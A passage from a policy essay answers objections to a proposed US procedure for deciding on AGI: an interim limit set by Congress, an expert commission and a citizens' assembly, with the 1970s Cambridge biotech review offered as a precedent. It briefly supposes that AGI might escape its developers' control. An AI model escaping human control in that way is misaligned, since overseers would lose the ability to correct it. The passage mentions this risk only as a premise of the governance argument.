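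The objection is stronger against the first step, the interim limit. If Congress won't pass one, the remaining steps will produce advice about systems that already exist, and this is probably the most likely way for the sequence to fail. But the commission and the assembly could start without a new law, and a frightening report might win the votes for a limit.

A country could lose its lead during a 27-month procedure unless its nearest rival is more than 27 months behind or agrees to stop. If the main danger is that nobody can control AGI, getting there first is no protection, and each government has a selfish reason to join a pause. If the danger is that a hostile government will control it, a country that waits takes a risk that no domestic procedure can remove. The sequence can only ensure that the country decides explicitly whether to take that risk, by having the commission consider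 the evidence about rivals and Congress consider any breach.

Another objection is that Americans have already consented by electing a president who prefers agreements with companies to regulation, and that they can elect somebody else. Representatives do have the authority to decide about AGI, which is why the example relies on Congress rather than a national referendum, but they have not yet made that decision. Voters in 2024 were choosing between candidates on prices, immigration and much else, and they could not have approved a review framework that did not yet exist. People in other countries did not elect the president or Congress at all.

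The last objection is that ordinary people cannot judge a technology that experts do not understand. Ordinary people can't estimate the probability that a model will escape its developers' control, so the sequence gives that job to the commission. But engineers have no special authority on how much risk to take for a cure, and the nine residents of Cambridge answered a similar question in a few months. Biologists on both sides could tell the Cambridge board what they knew, whereas some of the evidence about AI would be too dangerous to publish, and the assembly would have to take the commission's word for it. The assembly's recommendation will not be worth much if people don't trust the commission, so the commission needs to earn that trust before its first report.
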